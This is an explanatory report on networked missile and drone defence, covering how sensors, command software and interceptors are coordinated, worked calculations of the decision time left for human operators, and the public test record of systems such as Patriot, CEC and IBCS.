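# Networked missile and drone defence: how sensors and interceptors are coordinated, and how much time is left for human judgement

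## How a networked air defence works

Air defence means stopping aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. A networked air defence is a set of equipment that exchanges data and works as one system, even when its parts are many kilometres apart or belong to different services or countries. Its sensors find and track objects in the air or in space. Most are radars, but cameras, satellites, microphones and radio receivers are also used. Its effectors, such as guns, lasers and jammers, stop the threat. An effector that flies to the threat, such as a missile or an interceptor drone, is called an interceptor. The command and control system, made up of software, communication links and people, connects sensors to effectors by turning sensor data into orders.

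The U.S. Army's December 2020 air and missile defence manual describes the fight as building a picture of the air, classifying and identifying every object in it, judging the threat each object poses to the defended places, and controlling the units that fire. This report divides those tasks a little more finely and adds a final one, making six steps: detect, track, identify, assign a weapon, authorise and fire, and assess the result.

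### One missile, six steps

Suppose a cruise missile is flying low towards a town at 300 metres a second. (The numbers in this example are round and invented.)

A radar sends out pulses and listens for echoes. Hills, waves, birds and rain also return echoes, so the radar discards any that are weaker than a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the radar reports flocks of geese, and if it is too high, the radar detects the missile late. Each detection produces a plot, which is a report that something was at a certain range and bearing at a certain moment.

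Tracking software turns a series of plots into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity, with its uncertainty. Suppose a radar makes one plot a second, with a typical range error of 50 metres. Two plots give a missile's speed to within about 70 metres a second, so a prediction of where it will be in 20 seconds could easily be 1.4 kilometres out. Eleven plots, spread over ten seconds, cut the speed error to about 5 metres a second and the prediction error to roughly 100 metres, provided that the missile flies straight. With enough plots, the track becomes fire-control-quality, meaning accurate and fresh enough to guide an interceptor, which is a much higher standard than a display needs.

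Identification labels each track based on its behaviour (its speed, its height and whether it keeps to an airway) and any reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. A 1987 U.S. Army manual on the Patriot missile system lists the labels friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The missile in the example doesn't reply to IFF or follow an airway, so the system labels it hostile. Together, the labelled tracks form the air picture.

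The next step pairs launchers with threats, based on the air picture and on where each launcher is, what it has left to fire and whether it is busy. With one incoming missile and one launcher the pairing is obvious, but with forty missiles and fifteen launchers it becomes a hard mathematical problem, known as weapon-target assignment.

A person, or a rule that a person set earlier, then authorises the launch. The decision window runs from the moment there is a usable track to the last moment at which firing can still succeed, and identification, assignment and authorisation all have to fit inside it. After the launch, sensors send the interceptor updated estimates of where it will meet the missile. For the last stretch, the interceptor homes in using either its own seeker or the reflections of a radar beam that the defenders point at the target.

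The sensors observe the threat again around the expected moment of impact. Its track may vanish, break into pieces or continue as before. The system or its operator uses this to make a kill assessment, the judgement of whether the shot stopped the threat. If the threat is judged to have been stopped, the engagement (the use of one or more effectors against one threat) ends. Otherwise, the track returns to the assignment step for another shot.

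### What closes the loop

That return path makes the process a closed loop: the observed result of each action changes the next action. An open-loop defence would fire a planned number of interceptors at each threat without checking whether they had worked. SAGE, the American air defence system of the 1950s, already used this kind of feedback. Fighters that had met the bombers reported back to a computer centre, which used the reports to decide whether to send more aircraft or missiles, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Feedback also allows the system to re-task a radar that has finished with one threat, or a launcher whose target another unit has just destroyed, while the attack is still under way.

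Smaller loops run inside the large one. The tracker predicts where the next plot should fall, compares the prediction with what arrives and corrects itself. The interceptor steers in much the same way. In some systems these loops repeat many times a second, and nobody proposes including a person in them.

Feedback corrects only the errors that a person or machine checks for. If the system mistakes falling debris for a live missile, it fires a second interceptor at the debris. If it labels an airliner hostile at the third step, the later steps can all work correctly and still shoot down the airliner, because neither assignment nor guidance checks the label again.

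### Sharing a display and sharing fire control

A battery that fights alone runs all six steps with its own equipment. The 1987 manual describes how a Patriot firing battery does this: it searches a volume of air, identifies and ranks what it finds, launches and guides its missiles, and evaluates the result. One control station directs up to eight launching stations and is the only part of the battery with a crew inside during the air battle. The battery needs no outside help, but it depends on one radar. If a ridge hides a missile from that radar, none of the launchers can engage it, and an attacker who destroys the radar puts them all out of action.

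Units can help one another by reporting their tracks over a data link, so that everyone sees the same map. Isler (2026), in *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense*, argues that most present-day defences share information in this way but still fight as individual units. Each interceptor depends on its own battery's sensor, which must form its own track before the battery can engage. This is partly because of network delay. If a track in the example above takes ten seconds to cross the network, the missile moves three kilometres in the meantime. The shared track is then accurate enough to warn the town, but not to guide an interceptor.

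Sharing fire control means sending the measurements themselves, quickly and accurately enough for a distant launcher to use them as its own. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability does this among ships and aircraft. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes the method, which was developed from a concept by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Every radar sends its range, bearing and elevation readings to every unit. Each unit combines the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors, so that all units arrive at the same track. This depends on precise timing, so the units keep their clocks synchronised to within microseconds. They must also agree on where their radars are pointing, which they establish by comparing measurements of the same objects.

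A ship can use another unit's data to point its own radar exactly at a target, so the radar can pick it up with a single high-power look instead of a search. The ship can also fire at a target that its own radars never detect, and guide the missile entirely on the other unit's data. The laboratory calls this second method engagement on remote data, and it is the core of the slogan "any sensor, any shooter". Unlike launchers in a stand-alone battery, those in a network are not tied to one radar, so they may still be able to fire if a radar is lost.

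The slogan is more an aim than a description of most defences in service. Isler, a retired US Air Force general, now works for Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for the Integrated Battle Command System, the US Army's program for this kind of integration. He tells readers to take that interest into account. Physics also sets limits, since the sensor has to be accurate enough and the interceptor has to be able to reach the target. A network can also spread mistakes. According to the 1995 article, a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a whole network, so the system has to filter them further.

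Political concerns also limit what countries share. *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, points out that countries often refuse to share raw radar plots for fear of exposing their sources. Some will share only finished tracks or a summary picture. Software can merge finished tracks, but it has more trouble telling whether two of them are the same aircraft. Sharing them is still useful, because US and NATO systems, for example, can pass their tracks of Russian aircraft to Ukraine's Patriot batteries, which can then act on them.

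### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described by what happens at the moment of firing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets after activation without supervision. The first two differ when the operator does nothing. If the operator freezes or is busy with another track for the whole decision window, a system with a human in the loop does not fire and the missile gets through, while one with a human on the loop launches an interceptor, even if the track is an airliner.

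Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Under the directive's 2023 text, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even when an operator can override it. An air defence system that fires automatically while its crew watches "on the loop" is therefore an autonomous weapon. In the 2012 version, the U.S. Department of Defense already allowed supervised autonomous weapons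 to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time to respond, and against saturation, meaning more threats at once than the defence can handle.

Contrary to a common assumption, US policy did not require a human in the loop shortly before its 2023 revision, when CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The phrase has since appeared in US military targeting doctrine, but as a description of current practice that may change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the revised doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

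The same weapon can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has advertised it with an operator on the loop. Yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Air defence crews can face a similar choice between settings.

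### From SAGE to the present

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, first put this loop on a computer. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, a committee under the physicist George Valley found that bombers could fly under the beams of America's widely spaced radars. Closing the gaps required a dense network of radars, and only a computer working in real time could combine their reports. The speaker in a SAGE-era presentation, now in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2017), warned that fast bombers in a mass raid could arrive before the defenders had worked out their tracks. By September 1953 a trial network on Cape Cod could follow 48 aircraft and control ten interceptions at once, while Air Force operators started tracks, identified aircraft and assigned fighters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory records that in the network's first test series with live raids, 50 aircraft attacked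 Boston over eight tests in the winter of 1955–56, and 24 of the 62 defending fighters made an interception. By 1957 the rate was close to 100 percent, as long as the raid did not exceed the number of interceptions the system could direct. The full system had 24 direction centres, each with more than 100 operator stations. It was complete in 1963, by which time, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles.

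Missiles left defenders less time than bombers had, and the next generation of defences put the whole loop in a single ship or battery. The US Navy built Aegis around a radar that steers its beam electronically. Sommerer (2012) traces this design to an experimental set called AMFAR. Patriot did a similar job on land. The Cooperative Engagement Capability then began to link ships again. A prototype was first tested at sea in 1990, and the system deployed to the Mediterranean in 1994–95. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes tests that added radars on aircraft, so that ships and land batteries could fire at cruise missiles beyond their own horizon. Israel uses central command posts to link separate layers of defence, from interceptors that work in space down to the short-range Iron Dome. In April 2024 those layers, with American, British, French and Jordanian help, defended against an Iranian attack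 of almost 300 drones and missiles. The Integrated Battle Command System now brings the any-sensor principle to the US Army, and Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would extend it to space.

In those seventy years, software has taken over much of the operators' work. SAGE crews picked out tracks by hand, pointing light guns at their screens. The Cooperative Engagement Capability forms its tracks automatically and can apply one identification rule across a whole fleet. It needed no new operator on any ship, and its developers reported that it reduced the existing operators' workload. People argue most often about the fifth step, permission to fire. But whoever gives that permission relies on a track, a label and a choice of weapon that software may have produced, and can question them only within the decision window.

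## How many seconds there are to decide

The decision window is easiest to calculate when the interceptor starts from the place under attack and the threat flies straight towards it at a steady speed. Let D be the range at which a sensor first detects the threat, and L the closest range at which an interception is still acceptable. L is never zero, because a missile that breaks up just short of a town can still drop its warhead there. At speed v, the threat takes (D − L)/v seconds to fly from D to L. The interceptor has to reach L at the same moment. If it averages speed u, its flight takes L/u seconds, so it has to leave at least that much earlier. The first seconds after detection are no use for deciding either, because the software is still collecting plots. If tracking and processing take p seconds, the decision window W is:

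W = (D − L)/v − L/u − p

If W is negative, the defence can't meet the threat at an acceptable range, even by firing as soon as it has a track.

### Three worked cases

The numbers below are invented, and tracking and processing take 10 seconds in every case.

| | Slower missile | Faster missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range (D) | 25 km | 25 km | 5 km |
| Closest acceptable interception (L) | 5 km | 5 km | 1 km |
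| Threat speed (v) | 300 m/s | 900 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Interceptor speed (u) | 900 m/s | 900 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Threat's flight from D to L | 66.7 s | 22.2 s | 133.3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s | 16.7 s |
| Tracking and processing (p) | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Decision window (W) | 51.1 s | 6.7 s | 106.7 s |

The second missile is three times as fast as the first, but its window is only about an eighth as long, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15.6 seconds in both cases. A missile travelling at about 1,290 metres a second would cover the whole 20 kilometres in that time, leaving no window.

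Some equipment improvements add much more decision time than others. Against the faster missile, halving the tracking time adds 5 seconds and nearly doubles the window, while doubling the interceptor's speed adds less than 3 seconds. An extra kilometre of detection range adds about 1 second against the faster missile, 3 against the slower one and 33 against the drone.

Taking time to decide also means intercepting the missile closer in. If the defenders fire at the slower missile as soon as they have a track, the interceptor meets it 16.5 kilometres out, and each second spent deciding brings that point 225 metres closer. For the faster missile, the interception is only 8 kilometres out even if they fire immediately, and each second of delay brings it 450 metres closer.

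### Speed and number

Of the three, the drone leaves the most time to decide, at 106.7 seconds, but drones are cheap enough to send in groups. If thirty appear together and one operator has to judge each separately, that leaves 3.6 seconds per drone. With sixteen, it leaves 6.7 seconds per drone, the same as for the single faster missile.

Adding operators would help against the drones but not against the missile. Three operators could divide the thirty drones and have almost 11 seconds for each, but three operators watching one fast missile would still have only 6.7 seconds to decide. Faster tracking software would help more against the missile. Saving 5 seconds of processing would extend the 6.7 seconds to 11.7, whereas a single operator dividing those 5 seconds among thirty drones would gain less than a fifth of a second for each.

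With thirty drones and an average of 3.6 seconds for each, an operator who needs 10 seconds for a proper judgement can judge ten and never reach the other twenty. Those twenty get through if the system needs the operator's approval to fire (a human in the loop). If it fires unless the operator stops it (a human on the loop), it fires at all twenty, including any that are friendly aircraft.

The time available for each decision also depends on how the drones' arrivals are spaced. If drones arrive steadily, one every 20 seconds, the operator has an average of 20 seconds for each, however long the window is. Detecting them farther away then puts more drones on the screen at once but gives the operator no more time for each. A long window helps when drones arrive in bursts, because the operator can work through a backlog before the first deadline passes.

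If six of the faster missiles arrived together, one operator would have 1.1 seconds to decide on each. In a mixed raid, an operator who spends 3.6 seconds on each drone could use up half the time available to decide on a fast missile just by finishing with the drone already on the screen.

### Why low flyers appear late

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a low-flying missile stays out of view until it comes over the horizon. A line from an antenna at height h that just grazes the ground forms a right-angled triangle with the Earth's radius r, and Pythagoras's theorem puts the grazing point about √(2rh) away. A target at height H beyond that point adds √(2rH). The atmosphere usually bends the beam slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by multiplying the Earth's radius by a factor k of 4/3:

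Radar horizon = √(2krh) + √(2krH)

With an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres, this simplifies to 4.12 × (√h + √H), with the heights in metres and the answer in kilometres. The engineering site RF Essentials gives the example of an antenna 30 metres up and a target at 100 metres, for which the horizon is 63.8 kilometres. If the target descends to 5 metres, the horizon shrinks to 31.8 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would therefore give the defenders about 107 seconds less warning by flying at 5 metres instead of 100. The 25 kilometres in the two missile cases is close to the 26-kilometre limit for a radar and a missile that are both 10 metres up.

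A taller mast extends the radar's range only modestly, because the range grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 30 to 60 metres extends the horizon by about 9 kilometres, or 31 seconds of the missile's flight. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of 235 kilometres against the same missile flying at 5 metres. The *Mountain Top* tests therefore placed radars on a mountain in Hawaii as stand-ins for airborne ones.

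These figures are upper limits. GlobalSpec's *Understanding Radar Systems* notes that beams close to the horizontal take the longest path through the densest and most turbulent part of the atmosphere, and can also run into hills. A small drone flying at 100 metres clears the horizon of a 10-metre-high radar at 54 kilometres, but its echo may be too weak to detect until it is much closer.

### Ballistic missiles

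A ballistic missile burns its engines at the start of its flight and then coasts, mostly above the atmosphere. On the most fuel-efficient path, a short-range missile climbs to about a quarter of its range, according to Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*. That is enough to estimate its flight time. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres climbs to 75 kilometres, and an object takes about two minutes to fall from there. The climb takes as long as the fall, so the whole flight lasts about four minutes. Over longer distances the curvature of the Earth matters, and the standard equations for orbits give about 8 minutes for 1,000 kilometres, 15 for 3,000 and 32 for 10,000. (These estimates leave out air resistance and the time the engines burn.)

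*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated complete flights of 6,000 to 8,500 kilometres, using the same rocket for each type of missile. The flights took 15 to 35 minutes. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a flatter, shorter path that takes more energy, arrived soonest.

The defenders can't use all of that time, because the missile is launched from beyond their radars' horizon. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2019) quotes an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that a ground radar would detect the warhead of a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres about 12 minutes before impact. The window for firing is shorter still. Suppose that a warhead approaches at 3,000 metres a second, a radar detects it at 600 kilometres, and an interceptor averaging 1,500 metres a second has to meet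 it at least 50 kilometres away. If tracking takes 10 seconds, W is 140 seconds. The warhead is ten times as fast as the slower cruise missile but leaves nearly three times as long to decide, because it flies so high that the radar can detect it from much farther away.

It is also predictable. Once its engines have stopped, gravity sets its path, and a good early track shows roughly where it will land.

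### Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic means at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). Ballistic missiles with ranges of more than a few hundred kilometres already reach that speed, but newer hypersonic weapons travel a long way through the atmosphere and can turn. Some are cruise missiles, whose engines run throughout the flight, and others are gliders, which a rocket accelerates and then releases.

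Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider at Mach 10 would fly about 38 kilometres up. At that height, it comes over a ground radar's horizon roughly 800 kilometres away. The warhead of a 3,000-kilometre ballistic missile climbs to about 650 kilometres, high enough to be above the horizon from nearly 3,000 kilometres away. Because a glider crosses the horizon so much closer to the radar, RAND estimated that radar would give about 6 minutes' warning of one, half as much as for the ballistic warhead.

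Even then, as the American Foreign Policy Council notes, a radar track does not show where the glider is going. A glider that turns with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity, will be 9 kilometres off its original line after 30 seconds. An interceptor launched as the turn began has to make up that distance, and may not be able to. The crew can wait for a better prediction, but waiting leaves less time to fire. Late detection may leave time for only one attempt at interception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025).

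*An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat* (Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, 2025), published by the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes from the console operator's point of view an engagement that lasts seconds. It adds that Patriot's designers did not plan for threats that combine hypersonic speed with the ability to manoeuvre in the atmosphere.

Tracy and Wright think the loss of warning is exaggerated, and conclude that gliders are unlikely to cut an adversary's response time by much. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the rocket that launches a glider, just as they detect other large missiles, and the glider then becomes hot enough to track. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts its glide at 6 kilometres a second stays bright enough for older American warning satellites to detect for 19 minutes, which covers about three-quarters of its maximum glide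 range. Newer satellites could follow it for almost the whole glide.

US defence officials cited by the Congressional Research Service have said that existing satellites and ground radars are not good enough to detect and track these weapons. One of them, the former Pentagon research chief Michael Griffin, said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track. That is compatible with the model, since a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be bright enough to detect. But the model gives less reason for confidence about shorter-range gliders than about intercontinental ones. In the model, the older satellites can detect a glider only above 3.5 kilometres a second, and the newer ones only above 1.6. The shorter-range gliders now in development fly at Mach 5 to 12, or about 1.5 to 3.6 kilometres a second. On those figures, the older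 satellites would miss most of their glide. The newer ones would lose them only near the bottom of that speed range, or sooner if the glider were smaller than the one in the model.

The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of warning. Tracy and Wright estimate that after a glider becomes too dim for the newer satellites, it could still fly 400 kilometres forward or turn up to 200 kilometres to the side, threatening an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A government deciding how to respond to an attack loses little warning time, because it has known about the launch for many minutes. But the crew of a battery protecting one city in that area doesn't yet know whether the glider is heading for that city, and has to wait for a ground radar to detect it.

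Wright and Tracy show that turning can substantially reduce a glider's speed and range, and a slower glider gives the defenders back some of their time. They find that a glider must stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide to evade the best current defences within the atmosphere.

### What a distant sensor adds

A sensor closer to the threat increases D in the formula. If a forward radar detects the faster missile 60 kilometres from the town instead of 25, and its data take 3 seconds to cross the network, the window grows from 6.7 seconds to about 43. For the slower missile, it grows from 51 seconds to 165.

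This works only if the launcher can fire on the distant radar's track. *Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005), a paper from the defence company Northrop Grumman, describes several levels of help. A "precision cue" only shows the local radar where to look. That radar still has to find the missile at 25 kilometres, but it can then track it more quickly. If the cue cuts p from 10 seconds to 4, the window for the faster missile is 12.7 seconds. With "launch on remote", the battery fires on the distant track and its own radar takes over the guidance later. That would be enough for the 43 seconds, because the local radar can detect the missile well before the interceptor meets it at 5 kilometres. "Engage on remote", which the Cooperative Engagement Capability already used, also allows interceptions beyond the local radar's view.

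The defenders could give all 36 extra seconds from the faster interceptor to the people who identify the track and approve the shot, but they may need some of that time for other things. If they want time to fire again after a miss, and need 5 seconds to judge the first result, they have to make their first decision within about 21 seconds instead of 43. If they want to intercept the incoming missile at least 15 kilometres from the town instead of 5, they have about 20 seconds to decide on a single shot. Asking a distant headquarters for permission could use up a similar amount of time, and Young warns that a battery may not be able to wait for a central command post to make the launch decision.

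Young lists earlier launch decisions, a better choice of launcher and fewer redundant shots among the benefits of networked fire control, but not more time for an operator to think. Local operators can always override the system's decisions about their own equipment, and in many cases they approve a launch. In the fully automated mode, however, they "command by negation", which puts them on the loop. Young argues that the assessment of the battle should be automated because people can't take in so much information in the time available.

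Australian Defence Magazine's *Effective C2 the key to IAMD* reports that several Patriots apparently fired at some or all of the threats in an attack on Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar. This is a hint of how defenders behave under pressure. The article presents the Integrated Battle Command System as a way to coordinate such launches. That would save interceptors, but it would not by itself give anyone longer to decide.

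Operators get the extra time only if their commander reserves it in the firing rules. The software can calculate the last moment for a successful launch and hold fire until then unless a person approves sooner. In the example, an operator who used all 43 seconds would have time for only one shot, 5 kilometres from the town.

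## Combining many sensors into one track

A single sensor often can't produce a track good enough to guide an interceptor. A radar typically measures distance much better than position across its line of sight, and hills or weather may hide the target for part of its flight. Engineers use the term "fusion" for combining several sensors' measurements into one track.

### From detections to a track

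Before software can combine plots from two radars, it has to align them in time and position. If a missile is flying at 300 metres a second and one radar's clock is wrong by a tenth of a second, that radar's plots will be 30 metres out of place. If the radar also points a fifth of a degree away from its assumed direction, a target 100 kilometres away will appear about 350 metres to one side. Averaging a hundred plots cuts the random error to a tenth but doesn't reduce a constant offset, so networked units have to measure the offset and correct for it.

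The software then works out which plot belongs to which track. It predicts where each tracked object should be at the time of the new plot, and looks for plots within a certain distance of the prediction, called a gate. Suppose the prediction has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 30 metres and the plot one of 40. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the two is √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. A gate of three times that distance, 150 metres, will catch nearly all genuine matches. A plot outside every gate may be the start of a new track.

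Joining each plot to the nearest track can go wrong when aircraft fly close together. Suppose two aircraft are flying in line, with predicted positions at 0 and 100 metres, and new plots appear at 60 and 150 metres. The plot at 60 is nearer to the second aircraft's prediction, but pairing those two leaves the plot at 150 matched with the prediction at 0, a gap of 150 metres. Matching them in order gives gaps of 60 and 50 metres, which is much more likely. Trackers therefore compare whole sets of pairings, and some keep several sets until later plots rule most of them out.

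Once a plot has a track, the software uses it to correct the estimate. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In one dimension, let P be the square of the prediction's typical error and R the square of the plot's:

K = P/(P + R)

New estimate = prediction + K × (plot − prediction)

New squared error = (1 − K) × P

If the typical error is 30 metres for the prediction and 40 metres for the plot, K is 30²/(30² + 40²), or 0.36. A plot 60 metres beyond the prediction then moves the estimate 21.6 metres towards it. The new estimate has a typical error of 24 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the plot. A full filter does the same calculation with matrices, which lets it use the gap between the measured and predicted positions to correct the velocity estimate as well.

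Between plots the uncertainty grows again, partly because the target may turn. The filter's designers choose how much turning to allow for. If they allow too little, the filter gives new plots too little weight and the track lags behind a manoeuvring missile. If they allow too much, the track jumps about with every noisy plot.

### Two radars at right angles

Suppose a radar west of a target measures its range to within 10 metres but its position across the beam only to within 200 metres. It therefore locates the target accurately from east to west but poorly from north to south. A second radar of the same type, south of the target, has the opposite strengths.

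The software combines the measurements by weighting each one by one over its squared error. In the east–west direction, the first radar gets a weight of 1/10², or 0.01, and the second gets 1/200², or 0.000025, so the first counts 400 times as much. The combined error is one over the square root of the total weight, 0.010025, which comes to 9.99 metres. The north–south calculation is the same with the radars swapped, so together they locate the target to about 10 metres in both directions.

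| Radars | Error in the best direction | Error in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 m | 200 m |
| Two, side by side | 7 m | 141 m |
| Two, with lines of sight 30 degrees apart | 7 m | 27 m |
| Two, at right angles | 10 m | 10 m |

The second radar's location matters far more than simply having a second radar. Reducing the 200-metre error to 10 metres would take 400 radars at the same site.

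The calculation assumes that the radars are properly aligned. If the missile is flying straight towards a radar whose clock is a tenth of a second out, the combined position will be about 30 metres wrong, while the software still reports a typical error of 10 metres.

### Finished tracks or raw measurements

Units can send each other either their plots or the tracks they have made from those plots. If they send plots, each measurement is counted once, with its proper weight. Combining plots can also reveal a target that no single radar could follow. If three radars each detect a faint drone on half their looks, and their misses are independent, at least one will detect it 87.5 percent of the time.

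But plots need more network capacity, and many older radars can't supply them. Two US Army generals told Breaking Defense in 2020 that existing radars put out finished tracks in incompatible formats, so the Army has to modify the radars before they can send the underlying data. Each extra user or data source can also slow the network, and the generals planned to admit new sensors case by case.

Finished tracks make shorter messages, but combining them risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose ship A sends ship B a track with a typical error of 100 metres, and B sends it back as its own. If A's software treats the two tracks as independent, it will calculate a combined error of 71 metres. Combining four copies would give 50 metres, even though nobody has made a new measurement. A method called covariance intersection avoids this by assuming that the tracks might share any amount of evidence.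 It loses accuracy when they share none. With equal weights, it would give the two radars at right angles an error of 14 metres instead of 10.

The mathematics of fusion is well established, but making it work across real equipment has been harder. McFeely and colleagues describe the technology as fairly common and don't expect it to cause significant difficulty in a coalition. However, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, lists interoperability and coordinating engagements among the top five challenges for American missile defence.

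### Good enough to fire on

How accurate a track must be for fire control depends on the weapon, because an interceptor with a good seeker can find the target from a less accurate predicted position. Suppose an interceptor switches on its seeker 5 kilometres from the target and can search 175 metres to either side of the predicted position. The target would be outside that strip almost four times in ten with one radar's 200-metre error, but practically never with the pair's 10-metre error.

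The track also has to be up to date. If the missile turns with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, it is 250 metres from its predicted path after five seconds without an update, and the seeker misses it however accurate the original track was.

Young describes two ways for units to share an engagement besides using another unit's track to launch or guide an interceptor. In a "forward pass", the unit that launched the interceptor hands control of it in flight to another unit with a better view. In "remote fire", a distant unit decides whether to launch. The person who approves the shot may then have different information about the target from the crew beside the launcher.

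A network can also improve a poor track by re-tasking a sensor. Suppose a radar has time for one extra look, which would fix a target to within 40 metres. Using it on a track with an error of 200 metres would cut the error to 39 metres, whereas a track with an error of 30 metres would improve only to 24. The software can make this calculation for every available radar and track. In the right-angle example, it would choose the radar to the south over a second one to the west.

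If the software chose where to point the radar by uncertainty alone, the radar would spend its time on distant airliners. The software also has to weigh how dangerous each object is and whether an interceptor is already on its way to it. Each extra look at a known object leaves less time to search for new threats. The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) can tell Army radars where to look, but Major General Robert Rasch, who was in charge of developing it, told Breaking Defense that the other services would probably share their data but keep control of their radars.

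### Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability

US and NATO ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks over Link 16, a jam-resistant radio link. Users take turns to transmit in slots of 1/128 of a second, in a cycle that repeats every 12 seconds. If a unit reports a missile once per cycle, a missile at 300 metres a second flies 3.6 kilometres between reports. The receiving unit can project the track forward, but if the missile turns with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, it could be more than 1.4 kilometres from its projected position by the next report, often too far for an interceptor to find it.

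To avoid duplicates, only one unit at a time, normally the one with the best track, should report each object. The link's main advantage is that many forces already have it. It carries data both ways between Ukraine's Patriot batteries and NATO, so the Ukrainians can also share data about Russian drones and cruise missiles.

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares measurements instead, over its own radio network. The radios need a clear line of sight, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), so the Earth's curvature limits their range, as it does for radar. The Navy also puts CEC on its E-2D radar aircraft, which have a much longer line of sight.

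There is little public evidence of how well CEC works, although it reached full operational capability in 2005. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, an assessment from about that time, records that testers of the airborne version in late fiscal 2004 found faults already seen in ship tests in 2001, though the Navy later corrected or reduced most of them. In March 2025, the cruiser USS Chosin and the destroyer USS Mustin used CEC to track targets together. DOT&E reported that the exercises revealed performance problems in both CEC and Aegis but did not describe them publicly. Mechanical and electrical faults on the Chosin also shortened the test.

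DOT&E still has too little data to judge CEC's effectiveness on the Navy's newest carriers, on Zumwalt-class destroyers or with the current Aegis upgrade. The Navy expects to finish those tests in fiscal 2028. DOT&E also noted that in fiscal 2024 the Navy took no action on a recommendation, made four years earlier, to test the E-2D version. Outsiders therefore have little basis for the confident descriptions of CEC, though the lack of data doesn't show that it fails in combat.

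### The Integrated Battle Command System

IBCS is the Army's attempt to do something similar on land. Operations centres, radars and launchers connect through a network of radio relays, and any centre can assign a threat to any suitable launcher. Most of the praise for it comes from its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, and from the Army. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), the technical director of the Army office responsible for the program, calls it a "self-healing" network that automatically reroutes data when components are lost.

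The most detailed public test report gives a very different picture, though it is now ten years old. From March to May 2016, soldiers operated IBCS in New Mexico and Texas in three 72-hour periods, two missile flight tests and a series of simulated battles. DOT&E found that for most of the 72-hour periods, the screens showed multiple false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the real one. When the system was connected to Link 16, it produced duplicate tracks and had trouble determining which unit should report an object. Relays failed repeatedly, and each failure left operators unable to use a radar or launcher.

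The Army required IBCS to have a 90 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure serious enough to abort the mission. It achieved 6 percent. If such failures occur randomly at a constant rate, IBCS had one about every 26 hours, while the requirement allowed one about every 680 hours. Workstations also froze, and the median repair took 13 minutes, several times longer than any decision window calculated in the previous section.

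The Army put its production decision on hold that August. The Pentagon's inspector general also recommended a delay, warning that the Army could spend more than $400 million on a program it had not shown it could manage, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Should Postpone IAMD Initial Production Decision Until Testing Completes*.

A second major operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022, with simulated battles, live aircraft, three missile flight tests and a mock cyberattack. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* judged the testing adequate, but the results are classified. The program was approved for full-rate production in April 2023, which suggests the system had improved a great deal since 2016, but the public can't tell by how much. DOT&E recommended that the Army correct the deficiencies listed in the classified report, and repeated the recommendation the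 following year.

Testers learned little more about IBCS's effectiveness from a campaign in November 2023. The campaign was almost entirely simulated, including four Patriot launchers, and DOT&E found it inadequate because the computer models of a new radar were not ready. The campaign's main purpose was to assess that radar, so the finding isn't a criticism of IBCS itself.

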